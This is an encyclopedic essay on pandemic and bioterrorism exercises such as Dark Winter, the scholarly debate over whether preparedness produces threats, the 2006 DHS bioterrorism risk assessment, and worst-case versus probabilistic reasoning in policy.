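# Preparedness, pandemic exercises and the making of biological threats

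## Pandemic exercises and the claim that they produce threats

A pandemic exercise is a rehearsal of the response to a hypothetical disease outbreak. Health ministries, defence departments, international bodies and research institutes hold them to train staff, test plans and find where a real response would fail. Some depict natural epidemics, while others depict biological attacks, in which someone releases a disease agent on purpose. Many of the best-known are tabletop exercises, in which players in official roles discuss how to respond to a fictional crisis. Examples include Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, and Clade X, a 2018 exercise about a laboratory-made virus.

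No terrorist group has ever carried out a biological attack on the scale that these exercises depict, so officials planning for one have no casualty records to consult, and exercises partly make up for this. Since the mid-2000s, a number of anthropologists, arms-control specialists and political theorists have argued that exercises also help to produce the threat they depict. The people who run them reply that the shortages and confusion players discover are real, whatever the odds of an attack. The same argument is relevant to uplift studies, in which researchers measure whether an AI system makes people better at tasks involved in making a biological weapon.

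### How a tabletop exercise works

The World Health Organization's manual for health ministries (WHO, 2017) divides exercises into two groups, operations-based and discussion-based. In operations-based exercises, participants carry out tasks. For example, a laboratory team practises one procedure repeatedly in a drill, or several agencies send staff and equipment to a field site in a full-scale exercise. A tabletop exercise is discussion-based and takes three to eight hours. It is the only type in the manual that organisers can hold before any response plan exists, which makes it a natural choice for an event that nobody has planned for.

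In the United States, exercise designers can follow the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a federal doctrine. Under it, a planning team agrees on the purpose and objectives of the exercise before writing the scenario, the scripted story of the event together with its assumptions. The scenario should be plausible, realistic and challenging. Members of the team normally do not play, because they know what is coming. The order of work matters for the dispute because designers decide which abilities they want to examine and then devise an event that will strain them. An exercise about rationing vaccine, for example, needs a shortage, so the designers will write one in.

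The players take the parts of ministers, governors and agency heads. Some players hold these jobs in real life, but in the most publicised exercises former holders of high office have played the parts. A facilitator leads the session and gives the players "injects", pieces of scripted information written to draw out a particular response. In an invented example, the players receive a hospital's report of twelve unexplained cases in a port city at ten o'clock. At eleven they watch a mock news bulletin showing queues outside clinics, and an aide tells them that a neighbouring country has closed its border. After lunch the story jumps forward nine days, and a briefing officer tells them how many doses of vaccine remain. In the simplest tabletops, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, the story does not change while the players work through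 a list of problems. In more advanced ones the facilitator works the players' decisions into the story. How far those decisions can change the ending depends on the designers' assumptions.

Observers watch without taking part, and at a publicised exercise they may include journalists and policy analysts. When the exercise ends, participants and organisers hold a quick debriefing called a "hot wash". Evaluators then write an after-action report on strengths and weaknesses, with an improvement plan that should give each correction an owner and a deadline. WHO advises organisers to evaluate plans and procedures, not the performance of individuals. FEMA lists "changes in perceptions" among the possible aims of a tabletop exercise, so an exercise can meet its goals before anyone has amended a plan.

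### The reproduction number

In an exercise about a contagious disease, one assumption has an outsized effect on the story. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects; R0 is its value in a fully susceptible population, before immunity or countermeasures slow the spread. Three rounds of infection show what the number does:

- At R = 3, one case leads to 3 new cases, then 9, then 27, which makes 40 in all.
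- At R = 10, one case leads to 10 new cases, then 100, then 1,000, which makes 1,111 in all.
- At R = 0.5, a thousand cases lead to 500 new ones, then 250, then 125, and the outbreak dies out.

An outbreak grows while R is above 1. To stop the growth, the players must prevent a fraction 1 − 1/R of new infections, which is two thirds at R = 3 and nine tenths at R = 10. A designer who raises R from 3 to 10 therefore makes the disaster larger and much harder for the players to avert.

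### Rehearsal as a source of knowledge

Insurers can price motor cover by counting past accidents, but officials planning for smallpox in Chicago have no comparable events to count, so they must act one out or model it. In *Enacting catastrophe* (2008), the anthropologist Stephen Collier calls this way of producing knowledge "enactment" and traces it from American planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through the modelling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, to present-day assessments of terrorism risk. A weakness of enactment, compared with counting, is that its results depend on what the designers put in and cannot be checked against the event if it never happens.

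Pandemic exercises suit a style of government that the anthropologists Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff call preparedness. Officials who govern this way assume that a catastrophe will occur, whatever its probability, and work on the weaknesses it would reveal. In *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, Lakoff (2008) describes how this outlook joined, and perhaps overtook, prevention in American thinking about infectious disease over three decades.

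### What "producing a threat" can mean

Critics who say that pandemic exercises "produce" threats may mean that the exercises turn a vague possibility into something officials can plan and pay for, that they exaggerate its likelihood or size, or that they create real danger by spreading interest, materials or skills. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

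The idea that exercises make a threat official comes chiefly from Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a history of global health emergencies. In his account, American advocates of biodefence in the late 1990s had to persuade officials who thought of disease as a natural misfortune and could not say how likely an attack was. Warnings alone did not persuade them. A scenario exercise let a group of eminent people experience a simulated attack, which they could then describe to Congress as something they had been through, listing what had run out. Lakoff does not call the danger unreal, and he reports that the discovery of secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, made the advocates' case more credible. He is describing how people turn an uncertain danger into a matter for government, which takes work whether the danger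 is well founded or imaginary. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, WHO and others pressed countries that the virus had not reached to rehearse the arrival of a case. Those exercises also gave officials something new to plan for, in response to a disease that undoubtedly existed.

Officials who changed their minds, new offices, and budgets or plans that cite an exercise would all support this claim. Funding that began before the exercise would count against it, as would another event that explains the change equally well. Both occurred in the American case. Lakoff records that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was giving local health departments $40 million a year for bioterrorism preparedness before Dark Winter, and a few months after the exercise someone sent anthrax spores through the US post, so we cannot tell from dates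 alone how much the exercise achieved.

Milton Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, accuses exercise designers of exaggeration, which Lakoff does not. Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote the study for the US Army War College. He argued that designers had given their fictional diseases transmission rates so high that players could do almost nothing, and their fictional terrorists abilities that no known group possessed. By his reckoning, Dark Winter assumed ten new infections per case, where the historical average was three. Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, quote with approval his view that the exaggeration had been systematic and deliberate. It is hard to establish that it was deliberate, since a high transmission rate alone is not evidence of motive.

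Readers can test whether an exercise exaggerates a threat by comparing the scenario's inputs with the record of real outbreaks and of what terrorists have managed to do. Lakoff notes that the spread of smallpox has varied widely with circumstances, so readers can check where in that range the designers' choice falls. An extreme choice is not necessarily an exaggeration, because designers may want to strain a health system, just as engineers test a bridge with more load than they expect it to carry. At the top of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page, the organisers state that the scenario and modelling inputs were fictional. The charge of exaggeration holds if audiences took the stress test for a forecast, so the evidence has to include what the organisers told audiences and what audiences later repeated.

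Leitenberg quotes Gerald Epstein's congressional testimony of February 2005, which argued that defences take years to build and that the spread of biotechnology would inevitably put weapons within terrorists' reach. If Epstein was right, a scenario beyond the powers of any group in 2005 might still have been a sensible basis for planning. Leitenberg answers that "inevitably" may mean much longer than the several years Epstein had in mind. In *Bioweapons*, a 2005 review of an earlier book by Leitenberg, Pearson wrote that most public assessments treat an attack as certain over some unstated period and dwell on the worst consequences, while Leitenberg judges likelihood from a very small record and largely ignores vulnerabilities. Pearson thought Leitenberg was probably right that the likelihood was low, but that it might be higher than Leitenberg supposed.

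The claim that exercises cause real danger is the most serious of the accusations and has the least direct evidence. Leitenberg wrote that inflated predictions "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences", but he was referring to public predictions in general, not just exercises. Pearson warned that scientists who explore possible new weapons in order to assess them risk "stimulating and justifying the threats" they are supposed to defend against. An exercise could contribute indirectly by persuading a government to fund such research. Neither man suggests anything like the rumour, common online during the COVID-19 pandemic, that the people who run exercises plan real outbreaks.

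Strong evidence that preparedness produces threats would include a captured document in which a terrorist group traced its interest to American warnings, or a theft, accident or deliberate misuse in a laboratory built with biodefence money. Interest that came before the warnings would count against the claim, and the dates in Leitenberg allow a rough check. Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce biological agents between 1990 and 1994, and the exercises he lists begin in 1998, so none of them gave the sect the idea. Al-Qaeda's efforts ran from 1997 or 1998 until December 2001 and overlap with the early exercises, so it is possible, but not confirmed, that the exercises influenced the group. An exercise might also cause danger without exaggerating anything, because even an accurate warning could attract people who want to do harm.

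### The wider critics and the defenders

Theorists of security treat exercises as one example of a broader habit of acting on imagined futures. The geographer Anderson (2010) groups preparedness with precaution and pre-emption, which means acting against a threat before it has taken definite form, and observes that states drop bombs and track birds because of futures that may never arrive. Cooper (2006) describes a "biological turn" in American defence policy, after which the war on terror and public health seemed to face the same generic microbial enemy. O'Malley (2013) argues in *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society* that governments have responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by "bureaucratising" imagination, so that they put what is merely imaginable ahead of what is statistically probable. The sociologist Guggenheim goes further and cites preparedness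 as a case of politics producing disasters, in which the disaster serves to legitimate a policy. These are mostly claims about how threats gain official recognition, made in a more suspicious tone than Lakoff's, and they lend little support to the charge that exercises cause attacks.

The other side includes the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, which began in 1998 as a centre for civilian biodefence under Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who had directed the eradication of smallpox. Its staff were among the principal designers of Dark Winter and later ran Clade X. They present Dark Winter as a teaching resource, and their findings include a health system with no spare capacity and poor coordination between levels of government. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, told a House hearing in July 2001 that the exercise was only a test but that "our lack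 of preparation is a real emergency". That year Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that has since run tabletop exercises on biological threats for senior figures at the Munich Security Conference.

Nunn's reply is stronger for some of the weaknesses the exercise exposed than for others. Hospitals without spare beds would fail in any large epidemic, natural or deliberate, so noticing that problem was useful whether or not anybody ever attacks. A shortage of smallpox vaccine matters only if smallpox comes back. To decide how much to spend on the vaccine, a government needs some idea of how likely that is, which the exercise could not provide because the players had to take the outbreak as given.

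## Preparedness and risk assessment as two ways to govern an uncertain threat

In risk assessment, the usual approach, analysts estimate how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do, so that officials can compare it with other dangers and decide which to fund first. Officials who work by preparedness set aside the question of likelihood and look for weaknesses in their ability to respond. Critics can fairly ask why officials rehearsed a smallpox attack if they could have estimated its odds, but rehearsal may have been the best tool they had if nobody could have produced a usable estimate.

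### Two routes from a danger to a decision

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to pay for winter flu vaccine for people over 65. Using death records from many past winters, statisticians work out how many older people die of flu in an average winter, how many of those deaths the vaccine would prevent and what each prevented death would cost. The minister can compare this cost with that of cancer screening and buy whichever saves more lives for the money. A few winters later, the statisticians count again and learn whether the programme worked. In *From Disaster to Catastrophe*, an essay for the American Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Lakoff gives the name "population security" to the larger project, in which governments measure rates of illness, accident and poverty over long periods and then try to reduce them with sewers, pensions and safety rules.

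When the same ministry turns to a smallpox attack, it has no recent deaths to count, so officials rehearse the attack instead. If the players run out of vaccine and nobody knows who can order a quarantine, the officials will recommend more doses and a clear legal rule. The minister cannot tell from this list whether to fund these ahead of cancer screening. The list could also keep growing, since another scenario would reveal other gaps.

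Success is also harder to recognise. Officials can count the doses in store and rerun the exercise to see whether the players cope better, but neither shows that the ministry would manage a real attack. If no attack comes, they cannot tell whether the doses were a sensible precaution or a waste.

Even a real disaster may not settle whether preparedness works. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal planners were already using fifteen disaster scenarios that included a major hurricane, yet the response failed badly. Lakoff expected officials to blame poor implementation and ask for more of the same techniques. They might have been right, but if officials treat every failure as a reason to continue, no failure can count as evidence against preparedness.

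Lakoff's larger objection is that preparedness leaves out social conditions. People assessing whether a city is prepared look at its evacuation plans, spare hospital beds and power grid, but not at its poverty rate or the number of people without health insurance. Lakoff suggests that such conditions helped turn Katrina from a disaster into a catastrophe. Defenders of preparedness can partly answer him with "all-hazards planning", which FEMA adopted at its founding in the late 1970s. Under this approach, planners build abilities that are useful in any emergency, such as early warning and communication with the public. The answer is only partial because a warning is useful to people without cars but does not get them out of the city.

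### Swine flu in 1976

Influenza doesn't fit neatly into either approach, because its pandemics recur but at unpredictable intervals. In *The generic biothreat*, Lakoff examines the American flu scare of 1976 as part of the shift from prevention to preparedness. That February, a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a strain that scientists thought resembled the cause of the 1918 pandemic. They knew how deadly 1918 had been but could not say whether the new strain would spread. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The feared pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

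Ford's advisers had a record of past pandemics, but it was too short for them to estimate the odds for one strain at one army base, so they gave great weight to the size of the possible disaster. That reasoning is typical of preparedness, but the remedy, vaccinating people to stop a disease from spreading, was older. Officials who only wanted to be ready could have made the vaccine and stored it until the strain appeared elsewhere, without exposing healthy people to the risk of vaccination. The absence of a pandemic does not prove that Ford chose badly on what he knew in March. But a remedy can do harm even if no pandemic comes, so officials have to make some allowance for the likelihood of one even when they cannot estimate it.

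### Dangers beyond insurance

Well before anyone wrote about Dark Winter, social theorists had argued that the risk of some dangers cannot be calculated. The best-known version of this argument is by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose *Risk Society* appeared in English in 1992. Ordinary insurance works when accidents are frequent enough to count, each does limited damage, and most customers escape them in any given year, so their premiums cover those who do not. A nuclear accident meets none of these conditions because it is rare, its effects spread across borders and generations, and it can strike a large share of customers at once. Beck concluded that certain modern risks are incalculable.

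François Ewald, a French historian of insurance, wrote about the same kind of danger in his work on the precautionary principle. The principle allows people to act on a threat they can sense but cannot assess, before the damage becomes irreversible and without waiting for proof. In *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, Lakoff (2007) similarly argues that officials turn to preparedness when they cannot manage a threat with the methods of insurance.

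Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, distinguishes precaution, pre-emption and preparedness by when people act. Under precaution, they act once someone has identified a threat, even though the science is unsettled, and try to halt the threat in time. They might place a moratorium on a new technology, for example, and then argue about whether the measure is proportionate. Under pre-emption, they act earlier still, by setting something new in motion. Anderson's examples are pre-emptive war and the creation of new viruses as part of disease control. Under preparedness, they work on the aftermath of an event. British planners, for instance, have set up rest centres and evacuation points for the public, and anonymous industrial units that hold back-up communication systems for businesses.

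Anderson's distinction helps assess the claim that preparedness creates real danger. In Anderson's terms, a government worried about an engineered virus could restrict the research (precaution), make the virus first in order to study it (pre-emption), or store drugs and masks (preparedness). Only making the virus puts a new pathogen in a laboratory. One biodefence budget may pay for all three, and an exercise may encourage any of them. Still, a critic who blames a laboratory accident on preparedness needs to show that the exercise led to the research as well as to the stockpile.

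Anderson also distinguishes what governments do about a future from how they come to know it, which may be by calculation (as in a catastrophe model), imagination (a written scenario) or performance (a tabletop exercise). Planners may use any of these methods for any of the three policies. The contrast between preparedness and risk assessment is therefore loose, because it compares a way of governing with a way of finding out. A government could calculate which disasters most deserve preparation and then rehearse those. American planners described their fifteen scenarios as the basis of a "risk-based approach", but according to Lakoff's SSRC essay they had picked them for catastrophic scale and for plausibility, which even an extremely unlikely event can have.

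The anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash (2013) doubts that either calculation or rehearsal deals with the hardest kind of uncertainty, "potential uncertainty", which concerns events that could take a form nobody has yet listed. *Governing future potential biothreats*, her study of Israel's planning for pandemic flu, describes a further approach, "event technology", by which planners keep the uncertainty open while they act. By that standard, a ministry that has rehearsed one smallpox attack in detail has, like the statistician, replaced an open future with a definite one. The objection applies less to all-hazards planning, because the abilities it builds do not depend on one scenario occurring.

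### Pricing what nobody has counted

Insurers have not behaved quite as Beck's argument would suggest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle studied the industry and showed that insurers were pricing terrorism despite having very little past experience of it. The insurers did need help, and under a 2002 law the American government agreed to pay part of the losses from a very large attack. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, sees new ways of financing disasters emerging where the fear that catastrophe cannot be insured meets "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity".

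Insurers can get estimates of the risk from rare events from modelling firms. Anderson describes an infectious disease model by Risk Management Solutions, a leading company in this business. The software generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when the outbreak starts, and what countermeasures people take. The modellers base these on virology, epidemiology and case studies of past epidemics. They estimate the loss from each pandemic, then use the whole set to draw a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given sum. For example, if the curve puts the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year at 1 in 100, the insurer can decide whether to charge more, sell fewer policies or pass some of the risk to another company.

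None of the 2,000 pandemics has happened. The modellers enacted them, in Collier's sense, and turned the results into probabilities. Collier's history of enactment extends to proposals for using terrorism risk assessment in federal budgeting, so enactment and calculation are compatible. In principle, officials could attach odds to the attacks they rehearse, but those odds would be only as reliable as the record they were based on. A modeller of natural pandemics can check the inputs against several real ones. There is no such record for a terrorist release of smallpox, so the modeller has to rely on expert opinion.

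Insurers can also tolerate a bad estimate more easily than a health ministry can, because they can limit what a policy pays and refuse to renew it the following year. A ministry remains responsible however many people fall ill. Ericson and Doyle's evidence counts against the idea that nobody will insure catastrophes, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can calculate the risk of them.

### The American attempt to calculate bioterrorism

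In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, which were to guide spending on biodefence research and preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006 with a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute. The analysts ranked 28 disease agents, one of them engineered, by the risk that terrorists would use them and the deaths that would follow. DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method, and the Council appointed a committee of statisticians, risk analysts and biologists.

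The analysts borrowed their main tool, the event tree, from nuclear reactor safety. An event tree begins with one event and branches at each later step into possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A complete route through the branches is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the route. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's final report, describes a tree with 17 stages, some for the attackers' choices and others for the authorities' chances to stop or detect them. In theory there were up to 350 million routes for each agent, but many ended early, for instance when the authorities caught the attackers, and the number of scenarios ranged from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. For each agent, the analysts multiplied each scenario's probability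 by its consequences and combined the results.

Nearly all of this rested on judgement. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, and their answers may have depended on where they worked, since participants in a National Academies workshop noted that American organisations characterise biological threats differently. To estimate casualties, the analysts used models that track people as they move from susceptible to exposed, infected and removed. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, objected that the available data could not support such detailed models for any agent on the list, so the results looked far more precise than they were. All five had sat on the committee, and Parnell had chaired it. Their objection would apply equally to an exercise, because the DHS analysts, like exercise designers, invented attacks and assumed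 how each would unfold.

The committee's main objection was that DHS had modelled terrorists with fixed probabilities, as if they were earthquakes or faulty valves. If experts think a group is equally likely to attack any of ten railway stations, and the government makes nine of them impregnable, the calculated risk falls by nine tenths. But attackers who can see the guards will go to the tenth station, so the actual risk may not have fallen at all. The committee wanted DHS to derive the attackers' choices from the analysis, and suggested several methods, including game theory and models in which attacker and defender respond to each other.

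Parnell and colleagues argued that if analysts had applied the DHS method before 11 September 2001, the small probabilities for each choice of target and weapon would have multiplied into a number too small to notice. That is true of any single route through the tree, but the DHS analysts added up all the routes for each agent. A similar sum over every building that hijackers might have chosen would have been larger. The example therefore proves less than they claimed, but the objection that attackers adapt does not depend on it.

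In its reply to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) wrote that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities, and recalled that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had suggested at a meeting that they might have done so. It also criticised the alternatives, arguing that analysts who assume terrorists always pick the most damaging option end up with "worst-case based planning", which credits terrorists with knowledge that even the US government may lack. The models would need to use the damage that terrorists expect to cause, and there is little information about that. The department had a point, since an attacker who adapts to guards may not be able to predict an epidemic. But a minister choosing between defences needs to know how each one would change the odds, and asking experts to allow for adaptation in their heads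 does not provide that information.

The committee and DHS also disagreed about errors in the assessment. In its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), the committee had found the approach largely consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety. In its final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), it identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and it told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected them. DHS admitted to one mistake, which it said had made no difference. It added that a simpler method, run in parallel, confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the rankings. This agreement is only mildly reassuring if both methods relied on the same experts, and neither could be checked against a series of real attacks.

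The analysts presented their results in a way that defeated much of the purpose of calculating them. They divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all agents and did not publish the total. Two agents with expected deaths of 30 and 10 would come out as 0.75 and 0.25, and so would two agents with 30,000 and 10,000. Readers could tell which agent ranked higher, but not whether the overall danger was slight or enormous. The committee guessed that DHS had wanted to soften the stark figures, and judged that the step had ruined the results for decisions about managing risk.

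The assessment therefore had nearly the same gap as an exercise. In Lakoff's history, the designers of Dark Winter left out the enemy team that had played against American leaders in Cold War games, so the players faced only the disease. The DHS analysts included attackers but gave them fixed probabilities. Neither group could say how bioterrorism compared with other dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, thought the DHS process leaned towards high-consequence scenarios and took little account of what was known about terrorists' intentions and abilities. It called the process a real computational advance, but said it did not show how worried the country should be about bioterrorism relative to other forms of terrorism or to natural disease.

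## Worst-case reasoning and probability

Officials who cannot estimate the probability of a biological attack can still work out how high it would have to be for a defence to be worth its cost. Risk assessments usually calculate expected loss as probability times harm. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and would avert a tenth of the loss from an attack that did $1 trillion of damage. It would save $100 billion if the attack happened, so its expected saving each year is $100 billion times the yearly probability of an attack. That saving exceeds the cost if the probability is above 1 per cent. Officials then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below 1 per cent, which is easier than estimating it.

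People who use possibilistic reasoning base decisions on what could happen, especially the worst that could, without judging how likely it is. Players in an exercise agree to reason this way for a day. People disagree about whether governments should ever do so when they set policy.

### What a script does to a chain of steps

As in the DHS event tree, the probabilities of the steps in an attack multiply. In a hypothetical chain of five steps, a group with a 0.5 chance at each step completes all five about 3 per cent of the time. At 0.3 each, the figure is about 0.2 per cent, or once in 400 attempts. Scenario writers set all five probabilities to 1, with good reason, because a health ministry would have nothing to practise if the attackers failed at the second step.

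The story is misleading if someone treats it as an estimate. If one group makes a serious attempt every five years, with a 3 per cent chance of success, the yearly probability of a successful attack is about 0.6 per cent and the $1 billion measure is not worth its price. If success is guaranteed, as in the script, the yearly probability is 20 per cent and the measure saves twenty times what it costs.

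But multiplying can also make an attack look too unlikely. Suppose that half of all groups are able and have a 0.9 chance of success at each of the five steps, while the other half have only a 0.1 chance. Experts asked about each step separately would correctly say 0.5, and multiplying their answers would give 3 per cent. But the able groups succeed 59 per cent of the time and the others almost never, so the average is about 30 per cent. This raises the yearly probability to 6 per cent, which makes the measure well worth its cost. The experts' estimate is too low because it ignores that a group that has passed the first step is probably one of the able ones. Groups that fail may also try again, which would raise the probability further.

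Other links between the steps lower the estimate. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have biological training. If skill and motive seldom occur in the same person, multiplying the shares of people with each will overstate the share who have both.

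### The case for starting from the worst

In *Worst Cases* (2005), the American sociologist Lee Clarke objects to the common view that it is irrational to worry about improbable disasters such as nuclear meltdowns. He wants planners to begin with the consequences. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says possibilistic thinking should balance probabilistic thinking, which people have come to regard as the only rational kind. He also argues that modern societies concentrate people and make systems depend on one another, which creates the potential for worse disasters than before. If he is right, a reassuring record of past disasters may be a poor guide to future ones.

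A reviewer in Christianity Today called Clarke's use of "worst cases" fuzzy, and the vagueness has practical consequences. Planners can always imagine something worse, such as a more contagious virus or two viruses at once, so they have to stop somewhere. The natural reason to stop is that the next case is too unlikely. Planners therefore tend to rely on probability without having to defend an estimate. This objection applies to a policy of planning for the worst whatever its odds, but not to Clarke's call for balance.

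The economist Martin Weitzman gave worst cases a mathematical defence in a 2009 article on climate change. His argument concerns heavy tails, which means that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Imagine that a $1 billion disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, and that each disaster ten times as costly is only five times less likely:

| Loss | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss |
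|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million |

The least likely disaster contributes the most to the total expected harm, so an analyst who leaves it out misses more than half of that total. Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions the total grows without limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that those assumptions are very special and that, among other things, they have people giving up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. The least likely disaster can still contribute the most when the total is finite. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reported in 2020 that deaths from historical epidemics have a heavy tail, although the world's population limits how many people can die. Weitzman's argument therefore gives governments a reason to look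 hard at extreme epidemics, but it doesn't support ignoring their probability, because he reached it by multiplying harm by probability.

Bank regulators leave probability out of their stress tests, at least on paper. Since 2009 the US Federal Reserve has written scenarios for severe recessions and calculated whether large banks would have enough capital to survive them. It can find out that one bank is weaker than another without knowing how likely the recession is. These tests are the best model for a defender of pandemic exercises, but regulators give all the banks the same scenario and measure the results against a capital requirement. Pandemic exercises have no agreed standard for how severe a scenario should be, so when the players fail, observers may not be able to tell whether the health system was weak or the designers had made success impossible.

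### The case against

The British sociologist Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, sees the move from probable to possible dangers as a cultural change. He argues that people have come to believe that future risks are not just unknown but unknowable, and that this doubt about what knowledge can do encourages them to dramatise uncertainty. His examples are terrorism and the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. In his view, the precautions mainly made people feel less secure.

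Furedi has some support among people who run drills. In *cry wolf* (2015), a blog post about his article, a practitioner admits to often using worst cases to persuade management to pay for crisis plans and exercises, and concludes that plans should rest on probable threats and not on fear alone. This is one person's account and does not show how common the habit is.

The millennium bug is a weaker example than it seems. Few computers failed, but programmers had spent years repairing them, so the lack of failures might mean that the fear was foolish or that the repairs worked. Critics point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures, which supports Furedi, though those countries may have benefited from software that others had already fixed. Deciding out of cultural pessimism that nobody can calculate a risk is also different from trying to calculate it and finding out how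 hard it is, as the DHS analysts did.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes a more practical objection in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Precautions have worst cases of their own, so a rule of avoiding the worst may forbid both acting and not acting. A government that fears an engineered virus could make the virus to develop a vaccine, and risk a leak, or refuse to make it, and risk an attack without a vaccine. *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations* (Beyleveld and Brownsword, 2009) shows that precautionary reasoning is valid under some conditions, using Pascal's Wager, the argument that the stakes alone make it prudent to believe in God. Sunstein's point suggests that those conditions will be uncommon in public health, where acting and not acting usually both carry grave dangers.

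Sunstein also worries that strong emotions make people neglect probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, people offered $1 and $18, which is much closer to what the odds justify. A frightening disease scenario is more like the shock than the loss of $20. Sunstein objects mainly to ignoring the odds altogether. He still thinks that governments should give special weight to catastrophes, and in later work he has recommended break-even calculations for cases where nobody can estimate the odds.

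The best-known policy of this kind is the "one percent doctrine". In a 2006 book of that name, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that in November 2001 Vice-President Dick Cheney discussed the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1 per cent chance of it, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In the example at the start of this section, a 1 per cent chance justifies spending up to $1 billion a year on the measure, but the doctrine would justify up to $100 billion, as if the threat were certain.

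Cheney's defenders can argue that a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is enormous and that leaders who wait for proof may get it too late. That is a good argument for urgent action, but the ordinary rule of weighting harm by its probability already supports it, because 1 per cent of the harm is so large. Cheney's doctrine also lets leaders ignore the harm their response will do if the threat isn't real. This does little damage if the response is an intelligence inquiry. It also does little when AI companies tighten safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, since they can loosen them later. It does great damage if the response is a war, as in Iraq in 2003, where the biological weapons cited before the invasion turned out not to exist.

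### Why a detailed story seems likely

Imagining a scenario may change how likely people think it is, even when they intend to reason with probabilities. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some participants to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election, shortly before it took place, and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, people who pictured a good season for a university football team gave it a better chance of reaching a major end-of-season game than people who pictured a bad one.

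Both events were ordinary and fairly uncertain, so the results may not apply to a smallpox attack. A 1985 study by Steven Sherman and colleagues is closer to that case. They told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Derek Koehler's 1991 review found that imagining or explaining an outcome raised people's confidence in it across a range of tasks. Most of this evidence comes from small studies done long before psychologists began to preregister their methods, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

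Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge an event to be more probable than a broader event that includes it, which is impossible. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In the example most relevant to exercises, they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for a suspension and 0.47 per cent for an invasion followed by a suspension, although the first estimate should have covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

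Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's most famous problem describes Linda, a single, outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. In one version, 85 per cent of respondents thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or assume that "bank teller" means one who is not a feminist. In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues published a preregistered replication, with about a thousand participants, of a later study that tested these objections. The effect appeared for Linda, and ambiguous wording did not explain it, but it did not appear for a second character, James. The conjunction fallacy seems to be real but to depend on the story. The replication did not include Tversky and Kahneman's question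 about a Soviet invasion of Poland.

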